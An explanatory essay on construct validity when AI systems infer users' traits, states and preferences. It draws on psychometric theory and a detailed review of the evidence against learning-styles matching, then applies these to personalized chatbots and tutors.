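# Construct validity when AI systems infer users' traits, emotions and preferences

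## What it means for an inferred trait to be valid

Personalization means changing what a system does for a user because of what it knows or infers about that user. An online shop can reorder its catalogue using a record of the user's purchases. A chatbot that softens its replies to anxious users must infer the anxiety from their words, because nobody can observe anxiety directly. Psychologists faced this problem long before chatbots existed, when they wrote tests of intelligence and personality. They judge such inferences by their construct validity, the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a named quality for a stated use.

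### Four ways to form a user model

A user model is whatever a system stores or computes about a user, whether as scores, text or neural network activations. There are four common ways to build one, and products often combine them.

The oldest way to infer a trait is to score a questionnaire. The IPIP-50, for example, has fifty short statements, ten for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). People rate how well each statement fits them from 1 to 5, and the ratings for each trait add up to a score.

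Builders can also train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. It uses behaviour instead of a questionnaire. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes one that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, partly from how long the account has existed and the hours its owner is active.

Large language models let a system write its inferences about a user in prose. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested two ways of doing this at Google DeepMind, in a five-day study of 992 people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice. For one group, a language model turned the answers to a long intake survey into a prose "persona". A score on the psychologists' scale "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges", and a 4 out of 5 became "often stays on task". For another group, the model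 used only conversation. Each night it summarised the sessions so far, and the summary went into the chatbot's instructions for the next day. Both versions are easy to read, but neither phrase quoted from the persona includes a margin of error, so a chatbot given "often stays on task" cannot tell how reliable the underlying measurement was.

The fourth method, usual in recommendation systems, represents each user as an embedding, a long list of numbers learned from that user's clicks or purchases. Training moves the user's embedding closer to that of the item they chose next and further from those of other items. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (Tan, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compares embeddings with written profiles. Embeddings are good for ranking items, but they give people little insight into what the system has learned about the user. Written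 profiles are readable, but it is hard to train a model to write them because there is often no single correct profile to grade them against. Tan and colleagues instead reward the model when its profile helps to pick out the user's next purchase from a list of candidates. This is sensible for a shop, but a profile can help predict purchases without being true of the person.

### Constructs, indicators and latent variables

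Extraversion, anger and learning styles are constructs, qualities that a theory defines and that nobody can observe directly. People can observe indicators, which they take as evidence of the construct, such as a questionnaire answer, a click or a choice of words. A latent variable is the unobserved quantity that a statistical model places behind the indicators. Fitting the model does not establish that this quantity is the construct, but it is easy to treat the two as the same. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) argues that people who build computational systems often make this mistake, and that it is the source of many of the harms researchers call "unfairness".

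The simplest model linking the two levels is a single line:

observed score = loading × latent variable + error

or, in symbols, *x* = λ*f* + *e*. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the general form, in which many indicators depend on several latent variables at once. One latent variable is enough here. Suppose a builder wants to infer extraversion from three indicators, and rescales everything so that the average user scores 0 and a typical spread is 1. On that scale the loading is the correlation between the indicator and the latent variable, and its square is the share of the indicator's variation that the latent variable accounts for. The numbers below are invented, for a user whose true position is 1, somewhat more extraverted than average.

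| Indicator | Loading | Share of variation from the latent variable | Expected score | Observed score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with "I start conversations" | 0.8 | 64% | 0.8 | 1.1 | +0.3 |
| Messages sent per day | 0.5 | 25% | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Exclamation marks per message | 0.3 | 9% | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.6 |

A system that relied on message counts alone would take this user for a slight introvert.

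In practice the builder sees only the scores, not the true position or the loadings. But if the errors are unrelated to one another, the correlation between any two indicators equals the product of their loadings. That is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 for the first and second indicators, 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the first and third, and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for the second and third. The builder can therefore calculate the questionnaire answer's loading from the correlations. Multiplying the two that involve the questionnaire answer and dividing by the remaining one gives 0.40 × 0.24 / 0.15 = 0.64, which is the square of its loading, 0.8.

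Three correlations yield a latent variable with loadings that look exact, but nothing in the calculation identifies that variable as extraversion. If younger people start more conversations, send more messages and use more exclamation marks, age differences among users could produce the same three correlations.

### Reliability, and agreement with a criterion

Kearns separates the error term into errors that belong to the item, such as a confusingly worded question, and errors of the occasion, such as a tired respondent. In the message count example, 75% of the variation is unrelated to the latent variable. Suppose 45% comes from something steady, such as jobs that require a lot of messaging, and 30% from chance events that day. Two counts taken a week apart would then correlate at about 0.70, because the trait and the job both persist. That correlation is the count's reliability, the share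 of variation in a score that reflects differences between people rather than measurement noise. But the trait the builder wants to measure accounts for only 25% of the variation.

More data reduces random error but not systematic bias. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with height. The average of many ruler measurements approaches a person's true height, as long as the errors centre on zero. On dating websites, however, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, and collecting more profiles would not remove that bias.

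The obvious way to test a score is to check it against something independent, called a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguish two ways to do this. In predictive validation, the criterion is measured later. For example, an employer gives applicants a test with wooden blocks and then looks at how well they do the job. In concurrent validation, both measurements happen at about the same time, usually because the aim is to replace one with the other.

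Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) ran a concurrent validity check on an AI system in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* Thirty-three people talked with a language model that inferred their Big Five scores, and also filled in the IPIP-50 questionnaire. The two sets of scores correlated at between 0.38 and 0.58, depending on the trait, so they shared between 14% and 34% of their variation. These estimates are imprecise because the sample was so small. A correlation of 0.38 among 33 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.64.

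A larger sample would narrow that range, but it would not show that the questionnaire is a suitable criterion. The questionnaire is another set of indicators with its own loadings and errors. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychologist who wants to validate a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, largely because the patient leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. It is hard to see why that observation should be trusted over the test. If neither measure has been shown to be a suitable criterion, their agreement shows only that they have something in common.

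### A network of predictions

To deal with this situation, Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. They called the system of these laws a nomological network. Some of the laws connect constructs to each other, such as "anxious people have lower self-esteem", and others connect constructs to things anyone can observe. At least some must be of the second kind, or no observation could show the theory to be wrong.

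Their worked example starts with a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to justify using X to predict sweating. The claim that X measures proneness to anxiety needs more evidence, because X might instead measure academic ambition. The two interpretations imply different correlations with other measures, so the investigator checks those. X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how poorly the student thinks under painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, although a measure of ambition should correlate with them. No single result is decisive, but together they make the anxiety interpretation much more plausible, and the near-zero correlations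 contribute as much as the high ones.

The approach also explains how a measure can become more credible than the criterion first used to validate it. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot to the touch. The readings then proved far more consistent than touch. Measured melting points hardly varied, gas pressure rose with temperature in nearly a straight line, and physicists eventually developed a theory that explained why. When a thermometer and touch disagree, people now trust the thermometer. An AI system's inference could in principle become more credible than a self-report in the same way, but it would need similar evidence, such as stable results and regular relationships with other measurements.

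Cronbach and Meehl wanted validation to estimate how much of a score's variation the construct explains, rather than give a yes or no, and they showed how to set limits on that estimate. Suppose a theory defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variation is irrelevant to creativity, which leaves at most 84% that creativity could explain. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that plausibly calls for creativity, 0.60², or 36%, is a tentative lower limit. With only these two studies, the estimate is a wide range, from 36% to 84%.

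When a predicted correlation fails to appear, the fault may lie in either measure or in the theory, and the failure alone does not show which. People can also hold different networks for the same word. If one researcher uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on others and a second also includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test works will convince the first that it does not. If a company sells an "aggression score" without defining it, customers cannot tell whether it works. Still, Cronbach and Meehl hold that someone whose predictions keep failing cannot go on maintaining that the test reflects the construct.

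Researchers still use the network as a test, including on AI. Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Beyond Persona Prompting*, trained language models to answer questionnaires as people with given Big Five scores would. They gave these simulated people four new instruments, on grit, self-esteem, leadership and procrastination. Scores on each instrument correlated in the expected direction with the trait that research on humans identifies as its main correlate. They rest their case on these links because they had built the correlations among the five traits into the simulation, so reproducing those would have shown little. Likewise, a user model's prediction counts as evidence for the construct only if the builder did not train the system to make it.

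### Validity belongs to a use

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that validity applies to the meaning someone gives a score and what they do because of it, rather than to the test itself. Messick also used "score" for any summary of consistent behaviour, including verbal summaries. By that definition, the sentence "likes mental challenges" in a chatbot's instructions is a score and needs the same support as a number.

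A measure can fall short of validity in two main ways. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. For example, an anxiety score based only on trembling voices would miss people who worry quietly. A measure can also consistently pick up something outside the construct, which is called construct-irrelevant variance. The messaging job in the earlier example is a case of this. Most measures have both problems, and what counts as irrelevant depends on the measure's purpose. Messick gives the example of a test of subject knowledge with difficult wording. The wording makes the test unfair to poor readers if it is used to measure knowledge, but does no harm if the test is used to predict success in work that requires both knowledge and reading.

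In American health care, several systems chose patients for extra support by predicting how much their care would cost, on the assumption that the costliest patients were the neediest. But cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Obermeyer and colleagues, in an analysis that Jacobs and Wallach discuss, found that Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different costs, and that only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. The same output might have been good enough for forecasting a hospital's budget.

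Critics of Messick object that this definition conflates what a score means with whether anyone should act on it. The objection has merit, because a company could measure loneliness accurately and use the result to sell lonely people things they do not need. Messick partly anticipated this, treating harm from a bad measurement as a problem for the people who validate tests, and harm from a good one as a matter of social policy. For anyone checking an AI system, it seems clearer to ask about meaning and use separately and to require an answer to both.

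### Facts that are hidden and constructs that are not there to look up

Some inferred traits don't need construct validation because an auditor can count the system's mistakes by checking its inferences against an independent answer. A user's age, for example, is hidden from a chatbot but recorded on a birth certificate. Users whom OpenAI wrongly places in the under-18 version of ChatGPT can confirm their age with a selfie through an identity-checking service.

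Even a fact that is on record, such as income, can be inferred wrongly. In an example that Jacobs and Wallach take from Human Rights Watch, the British benefits system Universal Credit could count two monthly wages of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as £2,000 earned in a month, and cut the claimant's benefit. The bank statement was enough to expose that error. But no document states a person's socioeconomic status, which draws on income, wealth, education and occupation. An artist with a large inheritance and almost no earnings ranks high or low depending on how the researcher combines these factors. A mood or a learning style is even further from anything on record. Researchers can check whether two measures of such a trait agree, but they have no record to show which is right.

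In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) studied language models that rate callers' emotions and other states from recorded customer-service calls. They point out that people who build systems that adapt to such ratings assume, usually without saying so, that each rating indicates the caller's state, that a change in the rating means a change in the caller, and that the rating is dependable enough to act on. These assumptions suggest three questions to ask, in order, about any inferred trait. The first is whether the trait is real, in the sense that the score behaves as a theory of that trait predicts. The second is whether it is stable, so that the score repeats when nothing has changed and the trait lasts long enough to be useful. The third is whether acting on it leaves the user better off than treating everyone alike. A trait can pass the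 first two tests and fail the third. Schools adopted learning styles on the strength of questionnaires, and the idea spread for decades before anyone rigorously tested whether tailoring teaching to a student's style worked better than teaching everyone the same way.

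## How learning styles failed as a basis for personalization

Most advocates of learning styles hold that people learn more when a lesson comes in the form they prefer. A "visual learner" should get diagrams, and an "auditory learner" should hear the material explained. Researchers call this the matching hypothesis, or sometimes the meshing hypothesis. It is a complete method of personalization because it specifies both what to measure about each student and how to adapt teaching to the result. Researchers have also tested it many times, which is not true of most methods of personalization.

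### Seventy-one models and a market

Researchers have proposed many conflicting theories of learning styles. *Learning styles and pedagogy in post-16 learning* (Coffield, Moseley and colleagues, 2004) counted 71 models and treated 13 of them as major. Many of the other 58 were small adaptations of a leading model or came from doctoral theses that nobody followed up. The models differ on what a style is. The popular VARK scheme sorts people by how they like to take in information: visual, aural, reading and writing, or kinaesthetic (hands-on). Kolb's Learning Style Inventory sorts them into four types by whether they prefer concrete experience or abstract ideas, and whether they would rather experiment or reflect. Some theorists treat styles as habits that shift with the task, while Gregorc, who devised one of the major models, believed that styles are God-given and that working against one's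 own leads to ill health.

Kolb's own bibliography of research on his learning styles model had 1,004 entries by 2000, and the website for a rival model by Dunn and Dunn listed 1,140. Yet Coffield and colleagues found very few robust studies of whether the models improved teaching. They also thought that the creators of successful questionnaires earned too much from them to welcome criticism. *Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) reports that in June 2008 the Dunn and Dunn questionnaire for adults cost about $5 per person, and a basic certification course cost $1,225 before meals and lodging. One question on it is whether the respondent's desk is usually messy, and it is far from obvious what the answer indicates about how that person should be taught.

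Most teachers still believed in learning styles. *The persistence of matching teaching and learning styles* (Brown, 2023) cites a survey in which 93% of British teachers and 96% of Dutch teachers agreed that people learn better when they receive information in their preferred style. An example in the companion report *Should we be using learning styles?* (Coffield et al., 2004) helps to explain why. Megan, a college lecturer, gives her students a styles questionnaire, varies her teaching to cover all four styles, and sees most of them become more motivated. She has no control group, so she cannot know whether their results improved. Her manager is impressed and asks her to train other staff.

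Sceptical reviews were available for most of this time. *Ask the Cognitive Scientist*, a column published by the American Federation of Teachers, recounts that reviewers had concluded by the late 1970s that there was little evidence for learning-styles theories, and that reviewers in the 1980s reached the same conclusion. Few of the studies they reviewed were designed in a way that could have settled the question.

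### The crossover test

A journal commissioned Pashler and three other cognitive psychologists to assess the evidence on learning styles. They first set out what a convincing study would require. Researchers must group students by learning style, then randomly assign the students within each group to one of at least two teaching methods, so that some visual learners get diagrams and others get speech, and likewise for auditory learners. All the students must then take the same test. The results must show a crossover interaction, meaning that the method that is best for one group is not the best for the other.

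A study of this kind produces four average scores, two for each group. The table gives some possible outcomes, with invented scores out of 100.

| Result | Visual learners: diagrams / speech | Auditory learners: diagrams / speech | Crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group does best in its own mode | 80 / 60 | 60 / 80 | Yes |
| The same, but visual learners score higher overall | 90 / 80 | 50 / 60 | Yes |
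| Each group does best in the other group's mode | 60 / 80 | 80 / 60 | Yes, but it contradicts matching |
| Diagrams win for everyone, by more for visual learners | 80 / 50 | 70 / 60 | No |
| Diagrams help visual learners and make no difference to the rest | 80 / 60 | 60 / 60 | No |
| Visual learners score higher whatever the method | 80 / 80 | 60 / 60 | No |

The fourth row is the most likely to mislead. If the two groups are the same size, students whose lesson matched their style average 70 (the mean of 80 and 60), and mismatched students average 60 (the mean of 50 and 70). A researcher who compared matched with mismatched students would report a benefit of ten points. But giving everyone diagrams would produce an average of 75 and wouldn't require a questionnaire. Personalization has to beat the best uniform policy, which is the single approach that works best on average when used for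 everyone. A comparison with deliberately mismatched lessons can't show that it does.

A graph of the same row can also mislead. If the horizontal axis shows the teaching method, the lines for the two groups cross, because visual learners score higher than the other group with diagrams and lower with speech. If the axis shows learning style instead, the line for diagrams stays above the line for speech for both groups. Pashler and colleagues insist on putting learning style on the horizontal axis, because teachers have to choose between methods.

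The fifth row is more debatable. If diagrams were expensive to make, it might be worth finding out who benefits and giving diagrams only to them. Pashler and colleagues accepted this point from a reviewer, but said it didn't change their conclusions because they had found no such results in the learning-styles literature.

### What the 2008 review granted and what it could not find

Pashler and colleagues agreed with advocates of learning styles that people have preferences about how they study. These preferences are reasonably stable, since a person's questionnaire score on one day predicts their score on another. They also show up in behaviour. When Massa and Mayer gave college students an electronics lesson in 2006, the students' questionnaire answers correlated with whether they chose to have technical terms explained in words or in pictures. A styles questionnaire can therefore have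 some validity as a measure of what people like.

They accepted that people also differ in specific abilities, such as verbal comprehension and spatial visualization. But Massa and Mayer found hardly any relationship between preferring pictures and being good with them. Even the preferences are less clear-cut than the labels suggest. Brown describes a 2006 study by Krätzig and Arbuthnott in which students classified themselves as visual, verbal or kinaesthetic learners and also filled in a questionnaire designed to classify them. The two classifications matched for only 44.6% of the students. Guessing would have matched about 33% if the three styles were equally common.

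The reviewers accepted that different students can need different teaching. They took it as obvious that the best lesson depends partly on what a student already knows, and they found some crossovers elsewhere in educational research. In a 1989 study of fourth graders learning fractions, pupils who scored high on a test of cognitive ability did better on the harder problems after loosely structured lessons, and pupils who scored low did better after tightly structured ones. Other studies did not find this pattern, so it is not a settled rule, but the 1989 result shows that the crossover test can be passed.

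Pashler and colleagues found one learning-styles study that arguably passed their test. In 1999, Sternberg and colleagues had tested 324 gifted high-school students and picked out 112 who were much stronger in one of three abilities (analytical, creative or practical) than in the others. The students took a summer psychology course at Yale, with teaching that either suited their strength or did not. Those whose teaching suited their strength did better on two of three kinds of assessment. However, the result appeared only in heavily processed ratings, after the researchers had removed outliers without specifying why, and they did not report the plain average scores. The teaching was also little like anything the learning-styles companies were selling.

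Several well-designed studies contradicted the matching hypothesis. Massa and Mayer offered students help screens with either extra text or diagrams, and sorted the students by nearly 20 measures of preference and ability. None of the measures identified students who learned more from matched help. Cook and colleagues got a similar result with 123 hospital doctors in training. After the review appeared, Rogowsky and colleagues applied its design, asking adults to read or listen to passages from a history book and then answer written questions. Visual learners outscored auditory learners whether they read or listened, as in the last row of the table.

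Pashler and colleagues concluded that schools had no adequate reason to use learning-styles assessments. They also warned that many of the 71 models had never been suitably tested and should not be treated as disproved.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis pools the results of separate studies, so it can detect effects that each study is too small to show. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger's 2024 meta-analysis covered 21 studies that compared teaching matched to students' learning styles with unmatched teaching. The studies had 1,712 participants and provided 101 estimates of the effect. Matching helped on average, with an effect size (Hedges' *g*) of about 0.31 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.57. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, adjusted for small samples. A value of 0.31 would move a student from the middle of the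 class to about the 62nd percentile.

This finding surprised people who had called learning styles a myth, and it is hard to attribute to wishful thinking. Clinton-Lisell had been taught as a graduate student that they were a myth, and the usual checks did not suggest that researchers had hidden negative results. Yet in *Here's what happens when teachers tailor their lessons*, published in The Conversation, Clinton-Lisell says the benefit is not worth the time and money. The main reason is that crossovers, in which at least two style groups do better with matched teaching, were uncommon. They appeared in only 11 (26%) of the 42 learning outcomes on which groups could be compared.

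One of the 21 studies shows how much an average benefit can differ from a crossover, in which each group does better with its matched method. Cuevas and Dawson (2018) gave 183 students a list of 20 statements and told some to picture each statement and others to think about how they would pronounce it. Visual learners did better with their matched method, picturing, by 2.13, but auditory learners did worse with theirs, pronouncing, at −2.87. Picturing the statements worked much better for both groups, so auditory learners should also have been advised to visualize.

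The average of those two figures is negative, so that study lowered the overall estimate, but the same pattern can also raise it. In a 2018 study by Rassaei, people learning English read passages in which the definitions of new words came as either text or audio. On a delayed test of whether they could produce the words, matching helped auditory learners by 2.58 and hurt visual learners by 1.47. Audio was better for both groups, as diagrams were in the fourth row of the table, yet the average effect of matching is a little over +0.5, which looks like a substantial benefit. A positive average can therefore occur even when the same format is best for everyone and nobody needs a learning-styles test.

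Chance alone could account for the 11 apparent crossovers. If matching has no effect, the two teaching methods are equally good, and the estimates contain only random error, each group's estimate has a 50% chance of being positive. Both would then be positive 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, or in about 10 or 11 of the 42 outcomes.

This comparison is rough. The 42 outcomes are not independent, because some studies contributed several. All 11 crossovers come from seven studies, and four come from a single study with only 15 verbal learners. The count also treats a tiny positive effect the same as a large one. And 25% is the highest rate we would expect from chance with two groups, because it assumes that neither method is better overall. A method that is better for everyone tends to raise one group's matching effect and lower the other's. If it comes out ahead in any given group 84% of the time,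 for example, both matching effects are positive only 0.84 × 0.16 = 13% of the time. A few of the 11 crossovers may well be real, but the total gives no strong reason to think so.

Only five of the 21 studies met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that grades education research. Many of the others did not meet them because they did not report how reliable their tests were. Most of the studies with a crossover were among the weaker ones, and they shared no obvious feature that a teacher could use to predict another crossover.

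Most of the studies (85%) also left out people whose questionnaire scores did not put them clearly in one group. Rogowsky and colleagues' 2020 study of fifth graders kept 34 children and excluded 73. Lehmann and Seufert selected 42 students from a pool of 223. Excluding people this way is reasonable in research, because a sharp contrast between groups makes an effect easier to detect. But a school or an app also has to serve students like the 181 whom Lehmann and Seufert did not select.

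Finally, changing a lesson for all students can help as much as matching, or more. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger compare their result with a *g* of 0.70 for having students look at a diagram while listening to an explanation instead of reading it. Splitting a lesson into sections that students take at their own pace has a *g* of 0.32, nearly the same as for matching. Either change requires only one version of the lesson, while matching requires at least two and a test to decide which students get which.

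### False labels that worked

Even a real crossover might not be caused by the trait. In most of the 21 studies, people filled in a questionnaire about their preferences shortly before the lesson. Someone who has just said they learn best from pictures and is then given pictures may expect to do well and try harder.

In 2015, Moser and Zumbach gave students a learning-styles questionnaire but told them falsely that they had scored as visualizers or verbalizers. The students then studied material that either matched the false label or did not, and they scored higher when it matched. Whether the material matched their real questionnaire results made no difference. The benefit seems to have come from being told they had a particular style, whether or not they had it.

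That is a single experiment, and Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger call for more like it. Their own data provide a little more evidence. Only three of the 21 studies clearly gave the questionnaire after the lesson, when it could not have raised anyone's expectations. In two of these, matching had effects close to zero, between −0.12 and 0.17. In the third, text with pictures was generally better than text alone for both verbalizers and visualizers. Three studies are too few to establish a pattern, but their results are consistent with raised expectations causing much of the benefit.

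This result makes personalized products harder to evaluate. An app that tells users "you are a visual learner" and then shows them diagrams could improve their scores even if it assigned the labels at random. Users would report that the app understood them, and a comparison of matched with unmatched users would seem to confirm it.

Moser and Zumbach (2018) note in *Exploring the development and impact of learning styles* that researchers still disagree about whether learning styles are fixed dispositions or flexible characteristics. If feedback can create something that behaves like a style, a system that labels its users partly produces the trait it is meant to detect.

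### What labels do to other people's judgement

A label also affects how others see the person. Sun, Norton and Nancekivell (2023), in *Beware the myth*, described two imaginary students to 94 parents and 73 children aged 6 to 12. One student learned best visually and the other with their hands. On a scale from 1 to 4, the children rated the visual learner's intelligence at 2.88 and the hands-on learner's at 2.26. The parents gave 3.02 and 2.55. Parents also thought the hands-on learner was considerably sportier, so they did not favor the visual learner on every trait.

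In a later experiment, 200 parents and teachers predicted the students' report cards from one sentence about how each child learns. They expected roughly a B+ in mathematics from the visual learner and a B from the hands-on learner, with similar gaps in language arts and social studies. They expected the hands-on learner to do better in art, music and gym, and saw no clear difference in science.

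The participants were American and mostly white and middle-class, and they judged invented children about whom they knew almost nothing beyond the label. A teacher who has taught a child for a year might pay less attention to it. Still, Sun and colleagues cite earlier research in which parents' beliefs about a child's mathematical ability were related to how well the child did. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that reviews evidence on teaching methods, worries that a label may also weaken children's own belief that effort will help them succeed and give them an excuse for failing. Storing "hands-on learner" in a user model and showing it to a teacher is therefore risky even if the software never acts on the label.

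### The best case for learning styles

In 2025 Hattie and O'Leary reviewed 17 meta-analyses, which together covered more than 100,000 students according to the University of Twente's *Why is it time to move beyond Learning Styles?*. Their abstract, reproduced in Education Research Report's *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), reports an average effect of 0.04, close to zero, for studies that tested matching instruction to students' learning styles. Studies that correlated students' styles with their achievement had an average correlation of 0.24. By a standard conversion, that is equivalent to an effect of about 0.5, twelve times the effect of matching.

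Hattie and O'Leary argue that the correlational studies often confuse styles with strategies. For example, a questionnaire might class students as "reflective" if they go back over their notes and check their understanding. These students will probably get better marks, because checking your understanding is a good way to study. That would be a reason to teach every student to do it, but not to teach reflective students differently from the others.

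Defenders of learning styles can also cite meta-analyses. In *Learning Styles*, McGill (2025) contrasts Hattie and O'Leary with a 2023 Turkish meta-analysis, which reached the opposite conclusion that learning styles do improve achievement. A large positive result can support matching lessons to learning styles only if the underlying studies randomly assigned students to matched and unmatched lessons. Pooling more correlational studies would make the estimate more precise, but it would still not show whether matching improves achievement.

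A better defence of learning styles rests on the individual experiments that found crossovers. Kassaian taught vocabulary to 66 university students in 2007 and tested them in two separate weeks. Both visual and auditory learners did better with the matched method, with effects of 0.64 to 0.80. Kam and colleagues showed 60 people learning English a video lecture with or without captions, and matching helped the two groups by 0.76 and 0.79. These effects are sizeable, and they favour matching in every group. If even some of them are real, it is too strong to conclude that learning styles don't exist.

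Such results may still have little to do with style. Kam and colleagues identified their visual learners with a test of how much people rely on captions. People who find spoken English difficult probably rely on captions more, and would learn more with captions for that reason. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger raise the same possibility for the wider field, where a "read/write learner" may just be a good reader. In that case it would be more useful to measure reading or listening skill directly with a short test. A teacher could also see from a skill score that the student could improve with practice, which is not clear from a style label.

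A more modest defence of learning styles gives up on matching altogether. In *Einstein's Beams and Feynman's Colors*, Mishra (2025) agrees that "the matching hypothesis is dead" but argues that something was lost in the debunking. People differ in how they think and in what they enjoy, and a teacher who notices this may be a better teacher. The evidence against matching doesn't contradict that, but it does rule out using a questionnaire score to decide how to teach someone.

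### AI tutors that still use learning styles

Interest in learning styles has grown again in recent years. In *The nonsense learning styles myth has made a huge comeback*, Hattie told EducationHQ that he and O'Leary kept finding learning preferences on the websites of Australian and American teacher-training programmes, with no indication that they had been discredited. Language models have learned from the same material. Mishra showed in 2023 that they readily produced tables matching teaching strategies to visual, auditory and kinaesthetic learners.

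Developers are also building learning styles into tutoring systems. *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models* (Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda, 2026) reviews 41 studies on personalized teaching and learning-style models, many of which used generative AI. Some of the systems it lists are designed to predict a student's style from behaviour. More accurate prediction would not solve the problem, because even a perfect prediction of a questionnaire score is no more useful than the score itself.

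Nawarathne and colleagues acknowledge the criticism of learning styles and cite Pashler and colleagues, but they argue that generative AI makes rigid matching unnecessary because it can offer the same content in several formats at once and let students choose what works for them. They call this "multimodal flexibility". It is a reasonable way to design a course, and there is good evidence for combining words with pictures. But if every student can have every format, there is no need to identify anyone's learning style. They also depart from their own argument when they pair image generators with visual learners and narrated explanations with auditory learners, and when they claim that aligning teaching with styles improves outcomes.

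*A Prompt-Engineering Approach* (Basu, Kakar and Goel, 2027) describes a more careful version, which a Georgia Tech team added to Jill Watson, an AI teaching assistant already in use at several institutions. Students rate themselves as beginner, intermediate or expert and make five either-or choices, such as concise or verbose and "active" or "reflective". Several of these choices come from the Felder-Silverman model of learning styles. Their answers give 96 possible profiles (3 × 2⁵). The system includes the student's profile in the instructions that the language model receives with each question.

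Basu and colleagues say they treat these settings as preferences that users select, not as fixed psychological types. This avoids much of the trouble with learning styles, because the system doesn't try to infer a hidden trait, which it could get wrong, and students can change a setting that doesn't suit them. A student who asks for concise answers and gets them has received what they wanted, whether or not learning styles exist.

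The team has not yet measured whether the student learns more. They generated 2,910 answers to 30 real student questions and showed that the answers varied with the profile. For instance, students who chose "verbose" would get longer ones. Five current and former students of the course then rated a sample and could generally perceive the intended differences in how technical the answers were and whether their style was active or reflective. The team plans a pilot in Georgia Tech courses in summer 2027 and intends to assess effects on learning later. To justify 96 profiles, that assessment would have to show that students with different settings learn most from different kinds of answer.

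## Stating what is inferred and what it will be used for

Before testing an inference, a builder has to write down what the system infers and how it will use the answer, precisely enough that some result would show the claim to be wrong. No result could contradict a company's claim that its tutor "adapts to how each student learns", for example. Even if every student did equally well under every setting, the company could say that the tutor had adapted to each of them.

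In an invented example, a chatbot tutors secondary-school students. After five sessions, a language model reads a student's transcripts and scores how much the student "wants short explanations" from 0 to 100. Students who score above 60 get explanations of about 80 words, and everyone else gets the standard 250.

### What kind of thing the system infers

"Wants short explanations" sounds clear, but it could mean at least five different things.

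| Kind of target | What the phrase would mean | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The student has asked for shorter answers | Search the transcripts |
| Trait | The student favours brevity in most subjects, all year | Compare scores from different subjects and months |
| State | The student is tired or in a hurry tonight | Ask at the time |
| Preference | The student would pick the short version over the long one | Offer both |
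| Need | The student learns more from short explanations | Assign lengths at random and compare test results |

Traits, emotions, preferences and needs can overlap, since a preference may last for years or for one evening. But evidence of one is not evidence of another. A system could easily collect signs of a preference, such as complaints about long answers, and then act as if they showed a need. Advocates of learning styles made the same mistake when they treated students' preferences about teaching as evidence of how those students needed to be taught.

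A system can also easily store a passing state as a lasting trait. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, sampled three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users and had a language model answer psychological questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. Only 26–28% of the variation in the scores was between people. The researchers attribute the rest to people's changing states, but their calculation doesn't separate states from measurement error, so states could account for at most 72–74%.

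The share due to error may be large. Harry and colleagues scored every post by two methods, and the two scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. They point out that each post's whole profile across 26 scales was much more similar between methods, with an average correlation of 0.71. However, the scales have different response ranges and probably different typical scores, which could make even the profiles of unrelated posts look alike.

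A system can at least store the two kinds of information separately. The design in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026) updates an estimate of the user's current state during the conversation and keeps specific facts about the user in a separate memory. In the tutoring chatbot, "is in a hurry" should expire after the session.

### Degrees and types

The chatbot's cutoff of 60 divides students into two groups. Most learning-style schemes also sort people into types, a practice that Pashler and colleagues trace to a personality test, the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator. Myers-Briggs divides people in four ways, such as introvert or extravert, which gives 16 types. Objective studies have found little evidence that people cluster into distinct groups on this test. Without such clusters, many people fall near a dividing line, and the test gives different labels to people who are almost the same.

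When a test sorts people into types, a small change in a score can also change someone's type. Suppose the scores on each of four scales follow a bell curve, the test splits each scale in the middle, and people's scores correlate at 0.80 when they take the test again. The probability of landing on the same side of one scale both times is ½ + arcsin(0.80)/π, or 79.5%. If the scales are unrelated, about 40% of people (0.795⁴) would get the same type twice, and the other 60% would get a new one even though their scores were fairly steady.

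The chatbot's builder would need to justify talking about types by finding two clusters of students with few in between, or by showing that the best length of explanation changes abruptly at some score. Otherwise the target is a matter of degree. A cutoff may still be necessary if the chatbot can offer only two lengths, but its position should then depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and nobody should treat students who score 59 and 61 as different types of people. A language model can also write explanations of intermediate length, such as 150 words, so this chatbot may not need a cutoff.

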